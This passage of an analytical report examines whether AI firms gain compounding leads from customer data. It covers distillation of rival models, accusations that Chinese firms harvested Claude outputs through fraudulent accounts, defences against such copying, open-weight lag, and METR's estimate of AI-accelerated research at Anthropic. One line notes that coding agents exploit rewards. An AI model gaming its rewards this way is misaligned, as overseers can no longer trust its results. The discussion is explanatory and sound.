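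Other annotators supervised the agent while it worked. At each step they could accept its proposed action or replace it with a better one. This gives ByteDance corrections to its current model's mistakes, which is one of the main attractions of live customer data. The spoken explanations also provide the reasons behind actions such as clicking on a menu, which customers rarely give. All this is expensive, however, and the cost rises with every hour of recording.

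In *CUA-Master*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained an agent to operate computers by having it learn from tutorials on YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili. They searched for videos covering more than 650 programs. A stronger AI model turns each demonstration into a list of actions, splits the list into reusable skills and combines the skills into new tasks. Software then checks whether the agent has completed these tasks. When the agent keeps failing at something, the system looks for more material on it.

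Researchers trained the open-weight model Qwen-3.5-27B on about 127,000 examples. Its score on OSWorld Verified, a test of everyday computer tasks, rose from 54.6 to 80.2, close to Claude Opus 5's 86.3. Its score on WeaveBench, which mixes mouse clicks with typed commands, rose from 13.5 to 43.9. The model improved relatively little when it, rather than a stronger model, labeled the training material.

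All three loops depended on outside input, whether from a stronger model, paid annotators or other people's videos. None required the developer to have customers, although the stronger models may have learned from other firms' users. A rival with money and access to a good model can therefore make a lot of progress on this kind of work before selling anything.

### Where user data is hard to replace

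User data looks hardest to replace when only the user can judge the result. In the experiments, its benefits are clearest in creative writing, editing and answers tailored to a person's tastes. They are much smaller in maths and in operating software, where a program can check the answer and developers can generate as many tasks as they can afford. Coding assistants fall in between, because a test can confirm that a bug is fixed but not whether the developer wanted other files rewritten too.

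Most of these experiments used small models and public conversations, so they provide little evidence of what a leading firm gains from its private records. Comparing those records with substitutes on an equal budget would show whether they are worth having, but not whether a lead based on them would grow. To find that out, a firm would have to train copies of a model on 1%, 10% and 100% of its own recent conversations, spend the rest of each budget on the best available substitutes, and test every copy on live users. The results would show whether a rival with a tenth of the users could match the leader. Klein and colleagues did something similar with the search engine Cliqz, but no AI firm has published such an experiment.

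## How rivals obtain what a firm has learned

A rival doesn't need the leader's customers if it can copy what the leader learned from them. Training on customer interactions gives a model general skills, such as the ability to fix bugs it previously couldn't, and anyone who uses the model can see those skills in its answers. The firm's staff also learn methods, such as which rewards a coding agent will exploit, and they can publish these or take them to another employer. But the raw logs stay with the firm, along with what it has learned about particular customers.

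### Copying a model's answers

To distil a competitor's model, a rival sends it many requests, saves the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. For a request x and an answer consisting of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the rival's model to reduce

−[ln π(y₁ | x) + ln π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)].

Here π is the probability that the rival's model gives to each token of the copied answer, given the request and the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the total. If training raises the probability to 50%, it adds 0.7.

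A firm that distils its own model can learn more from each answer than an outsider can. Suppose the original model gives "February" a probability of 60% as the next word and "March" 30%. The firm can see both figures and train the new model to match them. An outsider usually sees only the word the model chose, and would have to repeat the request many times to estimate the probabilities.

A rival that copies an answer from a firm's model gets a complete solution, which a customer's thumbs-down doesn't provide. But the rival can copy only the skills its requests call for, so it needs realistic ones.

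### What imitation achieved in 2023 and afterwards

In 2023 many people in the technology industry thought that distillation would soon let free models match ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They gathered ChatGPT's answers from public sources, including about 50,000 conversations that users posted on the website ShareGPT. They then trained open models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this material.

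About 70 crowd workers compared answers from models trained to imitate ChatGPT with ChatGPT's own answers to 255 requests. They rated around 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of factual knowledge, coding and academic subjects, the imitations did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. The imitations had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the crowd workers often missed their factual errors.

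Copying a narrow skill worked much better than copying ChatGPT's general ability. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers about facts in Wikipedia, starting from ten examples. A model trained on these quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that type of question. For general ability, starting from a larger model helped far more than adding copied answers. They concluded that a weak model could match ChatGPT broadly only with an enormous and very diverse set of answers, closer in size to pre-training data.

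Rivals now have much stronger models to start from. They can also copy more informative answers, because newer models write out long chains of reasoning that show how to solve a problem before giving the solution. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI firm, reported training a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing reasoning by its model R1. The trained model solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult US mathematics competition. A Qwen model of the same size, trained with reinforcement learning and without R1's examples, solved only 47%.

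DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so it had access to the model's full reasoning. The result also fits the Berkeley finding that the starting model matters, since Qwen was already good at mathematics.

### Accusations of copying on a large scale

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). According to Lawfare, Anthropic later wrote to US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had collected another 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese firms. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) puts Alibaba's total from May to July at over 151 million exchanges.

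If the average exchange had 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, Alibaba collected about 300 billion tokens. That is 2,000 times the largest amount the Berkeley researchers used, but less than 1% of the 36 trillion tokens on which Alibaba pre-trained Qwen3 in 2025. The number of tasks is probably much smaller than 151 million, because a coding agent can need dozens of exchanges to finish one task. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own training systems.

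Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and the phone maker Xiaomi fed their users' conversations into Claude and trained on its responses. It suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one of its models to get more conversations to use this way. A firm that is behind can therefore get realistic requests from its customers and good answers from a competitor. This approach makes sense because users' requests were generally more useful than their complaints in the controlled experiments.

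Other exchanges came from resellers that give people access to Claude, record their conversations and sell the transcripts. The transcripts can include users' corrections and follow-up questions, so rivals get some of the interaction data itself.

OpenAI has similarly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported on 30 September in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Three weeks earlier, US security agencies had named six Chinese firms in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026): DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these firms' development and said it shortened their development time and cut their costs.

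The accused firms said little in public at first. None of the three named in February had replied when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state-owned newspaper. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, who used to lead a research institute at the Chinese AI firm SenseTime. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that he described the accusations as an attempt to hold back China's technology and pointed out that distillation is common in the industry. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method but objects to firms using it on Claude without permission. It later accused SenseTime of training on purchased transcripts.

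Anthropic can see which accounts sent which requests, so it is well placed to detect copying. It also has a commercial interest in the accusations, and outsiders cannot check its records. The agencies' account contains at least one error or omission. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September.

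Even accurate counts would not show how much the copying helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about China's AI industry as a whole. To measure the benefit, a firm would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and software tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but does not say how large they were.

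### Contract terms and other defences

AI firms' contracts usually forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. OpenAI's terms give customers ownership of what its models write but do not let them use it to develop models that compete with OpenAI. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using Claude to train competing models. A bank can therefore put code written by Claude into its payment system, but an AI firm can't use that code to train a rival assistant.

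A contract binds only the people who agree to it, and a firm that buys transcripts from a reseller may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. Copyright may not help either, because US law protects only works with a human author. A company can close an account that breaks its rules much faster than it can win a lawsuit in another country, which probably explains why AI firms rely so much on technical defences.

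Anthropic looks for groups of linked accounts, blocks requests that resemble distillation and makes some users it suspects prove their identity. It also shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full reasoning, which makes the answers less useful for training rival models. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI firms to share information about attacks and to alter their answers subtly when they suspect copying.

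These defences also affect honest customers. A developer who sees only a summary is less likely to find out where the model went wrong, and a customer the firm wrongly suspects might receive worse answers without knowing it. Even with these defences, it remains hard to stop rivals from buying conversations from third parties, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Martindale also reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

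A firm can protect a model better by keeping it from the public. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use. But a model with few users earns less and generates less interaction data. To learn from millions of people, a firm has to let them use its model, and some may work for a competitor.

### How far open-weight models are behind

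An open-weight release gives rivals the model itself, so they don't need to collect its answers. How much this helps them depends on how close the model is to the best models whose weights are private.

The research group Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the leading model from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the gap averaged 8 points on the index.

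The result depends on how Epoch treats uncertainty in the scores. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6. That was higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, which scored 150.0, but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November, which scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. Epoch, however, recalculated the index many times with random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

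Other researchers have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in different ways. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, using data from METR, an independent evaluator. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers computer-security skills, as does an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

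| Estimate | Lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, computer security | 6–7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, computer security | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

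The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests. Epoch also says that AI firms do not always release their strongest models, so the true lag may be longer than the published figures.

A lag of a few months can still matter to customers. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. With a lag of 4.4 months, the best closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as the best open models can. If progress speeds up, the same lag will mean a larger difference in ability.

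Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Measured in time, closed models have therefore kept their lead without extending it much, which is closer to a steady lead of a few months than to a compounding one. But the developers of closed models also have more computing power, so the lag doesn't show how much of their lead came from customers' data. It also doesn't isolate the effect of open releases, because the developers of open models also distil other models, read papers and hire experienced people.

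### How Cursor built on a Chinese model

Cursor combined an open-weight model with its own knowledge of what developers want. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the company compared models on their knowledge of coding, how well they predicted Cursor's own code and how efficiently it could run them. It chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as its starting point, which has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token.

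Cursor thereby avoided the cost of developing a large model from scratch. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. With chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second and rent for $2 an hour, this would take about 4 million chip-hours and cost about $8 million. Moonshot must have spent much more in total, since it also paid for researchers, data and failed experiments.

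Cursor then trained the model further, partly on simulated tasks based on the most common uses of its editor. The table compares the resulting model with the one Cursor started from and with two leading closed models of the time. Cursor ran the tests itself, except for Claude's Terminal-Bench test.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
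| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

The gain was largest on CursorBench, whose tasks resemble customers' work more closely than public tests do. Its requests are short and vague, and the median task involves 181 changed lines of code. But Cursor designed both the test and the training, so the result may overstate Composer's improvement. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot had used its own testing software and reported a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5, almost the same as Composer 2's. Part of Composer's gain on that test may therefore come from learning to work with Cursor's software.

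Another start-up could download Kimi K2.5, read Cursor's report and use many of the same methods. It would still have to learn which tasks developers request most often, and it would not have Cursor's live sessions for further training. The open-weight model let Cursor turn its knowledge of its users into a competitive product, and that knowledge gave it an advantage over other firms with access to the same model.

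Cursor may also have benefited indirectly from Claude and ChatGPT. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot used data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, and had been copying several American firms' models since at least mid-2025. If they are right, some of what OpenAI and Anthropic had taught their models reached Cursor through a free Chinese model, and Cursor used it to compete with both firms.

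### What firms publish and what they withhold

Publishing a method makes it available to everyone at once. Composer's reinforcement learning, for example, is based on methods from other researchers. In 2024 DeepSeek published GRPO, a method in which a model attempts the same task several times and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. The original method divides each attempt's distance from the average by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's scores are.

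This division can exaggerate tiny differences. Suppose three attempts score 1 and the fourth fails and scores 0. The fourth is 0.75 below the average, and the standard deviation is 0.433, so its adjusted score is −0.75/0.433 = −1.73. Now suppose all four attempts succeed, but the last scores 0.99 because of a minor flaw. Its distance below the average and the standard deviation are both a hundred times smaller, so its adjusted score is still −1.73. Training would discourage the minor flaw as strongly as the complete failure.

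In 2025, researchers in Singapore published a version called Dr. GRPO that leaves out this division and another adjustment that favoured some answers because of their length. Cursor makes both changes in Composer 2. It could take a firm weeks of expensive experiments to discover such a problem, but an engineer who reads the paper can fix it in an afternoon. Cursor has also published its own methods, and Meta has published what it learned about the risks of training chat characters on users' ratings.

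Firms leave a lot out of such papers. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with full information about the training data. A rival that downloads one of these models can use and modify it, but can't tell exactly how to make the next one.

Firms also protect information about how quickly they are improving. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic redacted evidence from a METR assessment because it could help other developers. Firms also have little reason to publish their failed experiments, since a rival that knows about them can avoid spending months on the same mistakes. But employees remember these failures and can take that knowledge to a rival.

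### Staff who change employer

An experienced researcher can bring a new employer years of knowledge on the first day. Such moves are easy in California, where many leading AI firms are based, because state law voids nearly all non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. California has refused to enforce most of these agreements since 1872, and since 2024 its law has explicitly covered those signed in other states. In 2002 a California appeals court also rejected the argument that a manager should be kept from joining a competitor because he would inevitably use his former employer's secrets there.

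Elsewhere, employers can sometimes delay a researcher's move to a rival. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-compete agreements of up to a year for some staff in Britain. Epoch estimates that open models lag closed ones by about a third of a year, so much of what a researcher knows could be out of date by the time they start the new job.

Employees who leave a firm can take what they know to a rival, as Anthropic's history shows. Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, founded Anthropic in 2021. The new company had none of OpenAI's customers or their records, but its founders knew how to train large language models and could raise the money to do it. Anthropic released Claude to the public in 2023.

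California's rules do not let employees take confidential files or disclose trade secrets, which are valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files about Grok before accepting a job at OpenAI. In September it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI, finding that it did not adequately allege misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to file a new version.

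Trade-secret cases against former employees are difficult because courts have to separate a company's secrets from an employee's general skill. A list of training settings in a downloaded file is easy to identify. It is much harder to prove that a researcher used a former employer's secret when they suggested penalising broken tool calls, since anyone who has trained a coding agent might have the same idea.

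Employees who change jobs can take methods with them, but not a complete archive of customer interactions. An engineer may remember that developers often delete a certain kind of edit, but cannot remember billions of tokens from those developers' sessions. Copying the archive would be much more obviously illegal than sharing remembered methods, and an employer can detect a large download more easily than a conversation. The new employer also needs enough computing power to use what its recruits know.

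### What stays with the firm

Raw logs of customer interactions are more useful to a firm than the skill that rivals can copy, because the firm can use the logs again to train a new model with better methods. A rival that distilled the old model has copied only what that model could do, and can't copy the new one until it is released.

An archive of customer interactions loses value over time, as Meta found with its chat characters. A firm therefore needs a continuing supply of new interactions more than a large archive. A rival that steals or buys a set of logs gets one batch of interactions, but the logs don't let it try its own model on the customers who produced them.

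Rivals have the most difficulty copying what a firm learns about a single customer. Suppose an assistant has learned that a bank's programmers never use a certain library because it once caused a failure. A rival could ask the public version of the assistant millions of questions without discovering this, because only the bank's own version has the information. The bank can still tell a new supplier, or share its history if it holds the records.

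Rivals do not have to copy everything to stop a lead from compounding. In the two-firm example, suppose that the smaller firm closes a fraction g of the quality gap in each round by copying general skill. A small lead then grows only if

4ab(1 − g) > 1.

If ab = 0.3, learning from everyone's use stops widening the leader's lead once g reaches one-sixth. The leader may still benefit from customers' reluctance to switch.

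### Whether fast copying discourages investment

If rivals can copy an improvement cheaply, a firm may decide it is not worth paying for. Anthropic made this argument in its letter about Alibaba, saying the copying turned American investment into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors" (quoted in Lawfare).

Suppose a firm can spend $1 billion to improve its coding model and earn an extra $200 million a month until rivals catch up. If rivals take eight months, the firm earns an extra $1.6 billion and makes a profit, but if they take four, it earns only $800 million and loses money. A firm that expects rivals to catch up quickly may therefore decide against an improvement that would have benefited every firm's customers.

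Competition from copies already affects what customers can buy. Mozilla found an open-weight model that scored two points below Anthropic's Fable 5 on a broad index of ability and cost 30% as much. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the newest open models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. Closed firms may have to lower their prices, which would leave them less money for research.

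But a leader that fears being overtaken has a reason to keep investing. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, innovation nearly stops once one firm dominates, because its competitor has given up. Copying can keep the competitor in the market, and then the leader loses customers within months if it stops improving. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have so far spent huge sums on new models despite the threat of copying, though nobody knows how much they would have spent if copying were impossible.

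Fast copying is also likely to change what firms invest in. Suppose learning from customers adds $60 million a month to a firm's profit through general skill and $20 million a month through knowledge of individual customers. If rivals copy the general skill after four months, it will have added $240 million by then. If customers stay for two years, the knowledge of individual customers adds $480 million. Such a firm has good reason to work on memory, customised models and software that fits closely into a customer's business. It should also want to keep customers' histories, even if training a general model on them gives it only a short lead.

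## Whether the firms with the most users have pulled ahead

In late 2026, a firm's number of users is a poor guide to how good its models are. If a firm with enough users could pull ahead by learning from them faster than its rivals could copy it, the firms with the most users should have the best models by now.

### Users, revenue and test scores

The table compares four firms on two indexes, each combining many ability tests into a single score. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI also used to measure how far open-weight models lag. The other is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. A dash marks a missing figure.

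| Firm | Users | Revenue | Epoch index | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Over 3 billion a day, all apps | About $200 billion in 2025 | – | 44 |
| OpenAI | 1.2 billion a week | Up to about $50 billion a year by July 2026 | About 174 | Second place |
| Google | 1 billion a month, Gemini app | About $400 billion in 2025 | 166 | 53 |
| Anthropic | Far fewer consumers, many businesses | $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | 174 | 65 |

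OpenAI's user count comes from its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and Google's comes from an announcement by its parent company, Alphabet, on 28 October. Meta's and Google's revenue figures cover the whole company, and most of that revenue comes from advertising. OpenAI's revenue is inferred from its combined revenue with Anthropic, which Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) puts at $100 billion a year by July. Anthropic probably earned at least half of that, so OpenAI probably earned no more than half.

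Anthropic's scores are for Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Epoch reported on 17 November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Google's scores are for Gemini 4 Argon and come from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google has since released more Gemini 4 models, so these scores may understate its position. Meta's score is for Muse Wonder, though Meta has a stronger version.

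Meta has by far the largest audience and the lowest score. People use its apps for other things, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, because Meta said in May 2025 that its chatbot, Meta AI, had a billion monthly users. Anthropic has the smallest consumer audience of the four and leads or ties for first on both indexes. OpenAI fits the theory better, with the most popular chatbot and a model close to the top.

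Revenue growth does not follow audience size either. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. In April 2026, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*.

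Anthropic's lead among customers was not secure. Growing tenfold in a year requires about 78% growth every quarter. Anthropic grew 45% in the third quarter, a rate that would produce about 4.4-fold growth over a year. If weaker models were part of the reason for the slower growth, as Mowshowitz thinks, what Anthropic had learned from customers did not keep it from falling behind for a few months.

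### Google's fall and return

In August 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was no longer at the frontier, according to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). By the end of September, Gemini 4 Argon had matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Argon scored 53, which was 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous large model, released more than seven months earlier.

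Google's position relative to its rivals changed much more than its audience did. The Gemini app had 650 million monthly users in the autumn of 2025 and a billion a year later. Google's models fell behind while that audience was growing, then caught up within weeks. They caught up far too quickly for a gradual build-up of user data to be the main cause.

In October, Google's Argon scored three points below Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were tied for first on the Epoch index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Google was between two and three months behind.

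ChatGPT's audience grew by about half over roughly the same period, from more than 800 million weekly users to 1.2 billion, while Gemini's grew by 54%. The two firms count users differently, but there is no sign in these figures that ChatGPT, the larger chatbot, is pulling away from Gemini.

### Why the comparison is weak evidence

If we rank the four firms by audience and then by ability, Meta goes from first to last, Anthropic goes from last to first, and the other two stay in place. With so few firms, two unrelated rankings would be at least this opposed by chance one time in six.

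The firms also differ in ways that matter more than how many users they have. Alphabet plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power over several years. Spending cannot explain everything, because Meta also plans to spend up to $145 billion this year. Staff matter too, and Meta had to rebuild its AI division in 2025.

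People also use the products differently. Many of Anthropic's customers write software, and a few million coding sessions may teach a model more than a billion requests for recipes and birthday messages. So Anthropic's lead is consistent with a strong data loop in coding, even if Meta's position suggests a weak one in casual chat.

Anthropic does not train on business customers' data by default, so much of the most valuable use of Claude contributes no training data. Outsiders do not know how many developers with personal accounts allow training on their sessions, or how much those sessions improve the models.

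Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* attributes Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. It adds that the lead could be fleeting and that one firm is unlikely to take the whole market.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A firm could also build a compounding lead without its customers' data. If its best model helps its researchers, they can build a better model sooner, and that model helps them more. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's investor filing to mean that it is the company's core business plan. By his summary, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not succeed at this.

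METR, the independent evaluator, tried to measure how far this had gone. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main figures.

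| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main measurement | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. For example, if Anthropic's speed rose from 1 to 2, it would have reached only 1.2 without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

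The figure for all developers is lower, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to tests than other firms' models. METR measured only well-specified tasks, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to other work.

The result surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The unreleased models make it harder to believe that Anthropic made one large jump in 2026 and otherwise kept to its old pace, although someone looking only at released models could still argue this.

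#### What Anthropic kept out of the assessment

Readers cannot check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down.

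Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR took no payment, but it depends on AI firms for access and acknowledges that criticising their redactions could reduce that access.

#### Whether a lead in research would compound

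Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 10-point lead on the Epoch index speeds up the leader's research enough to add 7 points to the lead in a year. If nothing leaked, the lead would grow from 10 points to 17. If rivals then closed half the gap by copying, it would shrink to 8.5. In general, if research help multiplies the lead by 1 + k and copying removes a fraction g of it, the lead grows only if

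(1 + k)(1 − g) > 1.

With k = 0.7, copying stops the lead from growing once g reaches about 41%.

When researchers change employers, they take methods with them. If AI agents make more of the discoveries instead, a firm might be able to keep those discoveries secret for longer. Rivals could still distil the finished model after its release.

So far, the scores do not show one firm pulling ahead. OpenAI roughly tied Anthropic in November, so if Anthropic has doubled its speed, OpenAI has probably sped up too. But the tie covers only released models, and Anthropic may have a larger lead with models it has not released.

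This loop also uses a kind of interaction data. By June 2026, Anthropic's engineers were writing more than 80% of their merged code with Claude, according to figures in Flybridge's *The Continual Learning Opportunity*. Their sessions record difficult research work, which the firm can learn from without a customer's permission. In a test of choosing the next step in a real experiment, the best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

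#### Google DeepMind's account

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the lab's own AI research and development in October, although AI was automating some parts of the process.

Google DeepMind was already using AI to write most of its production code. Between April and September, the share of code changes in which AI did about three-quarters of the work rose from 44% to 91%, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). About 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

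Faster coding may speed up a research project only modestly, because researchers still have to choose experiments, wait for computers to run them and interpret the results. If coding takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project takes 73% as long as before, which makes it 1.37 times as fast overall.

On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. His statement and the safety report could both be true, because AI can do a lot of useful work without raising the overall rate of progress. Their different audiences may also explain part of the difference. A safety report that finds rapid acceleration can oblige a firm to take precautions, while a confident interview helps to sell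 its models.

METR had the advantage of being an outsider at Anthropic, but Google DeepMind could use all its own evidence. Neither has shown that anything Anthropic's customers typed is speeding it up.

### How easily customers switch

Switching between coding tools seems easy. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, says nothing stops him from starting a project with OpenAI's Codex and finishing it with Claude Code. He concludes in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that AI models currently have no switching costs.

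Switching suppliers takes work for large companies, which have to approve the new supplier, test its model and rewrite the instructions that worked with the old one. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that has invested in Anthropic, only 11% of companies had changed their model supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Companies also divide their work among several models. In a survey of 100 chief information officers by another investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, 37% used five or more models in 2025, up from 29% a year earlier.

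When a company uses several AI models at once, it weakens the data loop because each supplier sees only part of the company's work. A supplier that falls behind loses the next task without the company having to cancel anything. Rivals also benefit because they get records from the same customers as the leader.

Consumers seem less likely to try rival chatbots. Andreessen Horowitz estimated in late 2025 that fewer than one in ten weekly ChatGPT users also visited another large chatbot. This may reflect habit as well as quality. In the search experiment by Allcott and colleagues, many Google users who were paid to try Bing kept using it afterwards.

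Firms can also attract customers to new models with low prices, as the challenger does in Hagiu and Wright's theory. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at half price. Artificial Analysis calculated that Argon cost $1.99 per test task at that price and would cost $3.98 at full price, compared with $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra.

#### Moving a chatbot's memory

Memory gives customers a more personal reason to stay, because a new chatbot has no record of their job, family or writing style.

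This memory is currently easy to move, because chatbots mostly store it as text. By spring 2026, Anthropic and Google both offered tools for importing it. The user pastes a prepared request into the old chatbot, which lists its stored memories. The user then gives that list to the new chatbot. Google's tool can also import an archive of old chats.

The list will be incomplete, and it cannot carry over habits that the user never put into words, but it makes it easier to try a rival. European privacy law also gives people a right to move data they provided to one service to another, although regulators' guidance excludes what a firm has inferred about them.

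Suppose a company gets $100,000 a month of value from an assistant that knows its business. A new assistant would provide 60% of that value in the first month, 75% in the second, 90% in the third and all of it afterwards. Switching would therefore cost the company $75,000 in lost value, and if the new assistant charged $10,000 a month less, the company would need seven and a half months to recover that. If transferring the old assistant's memory to the new one cut the loss to $15,000, the company would recover it in six weeks.

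### What competition authorities think

Competition authorities generally treat data as one of several possible barriers to entry. In June 2023, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote that the amount and quality of data needed to train a model could make it hard for newcomers to enter. In a joint statement on AI in July 2024, the FTC, the US Justice Department, the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority listed data among the key inputs that a few firms might control, alongside chips, computing power and technical experts.

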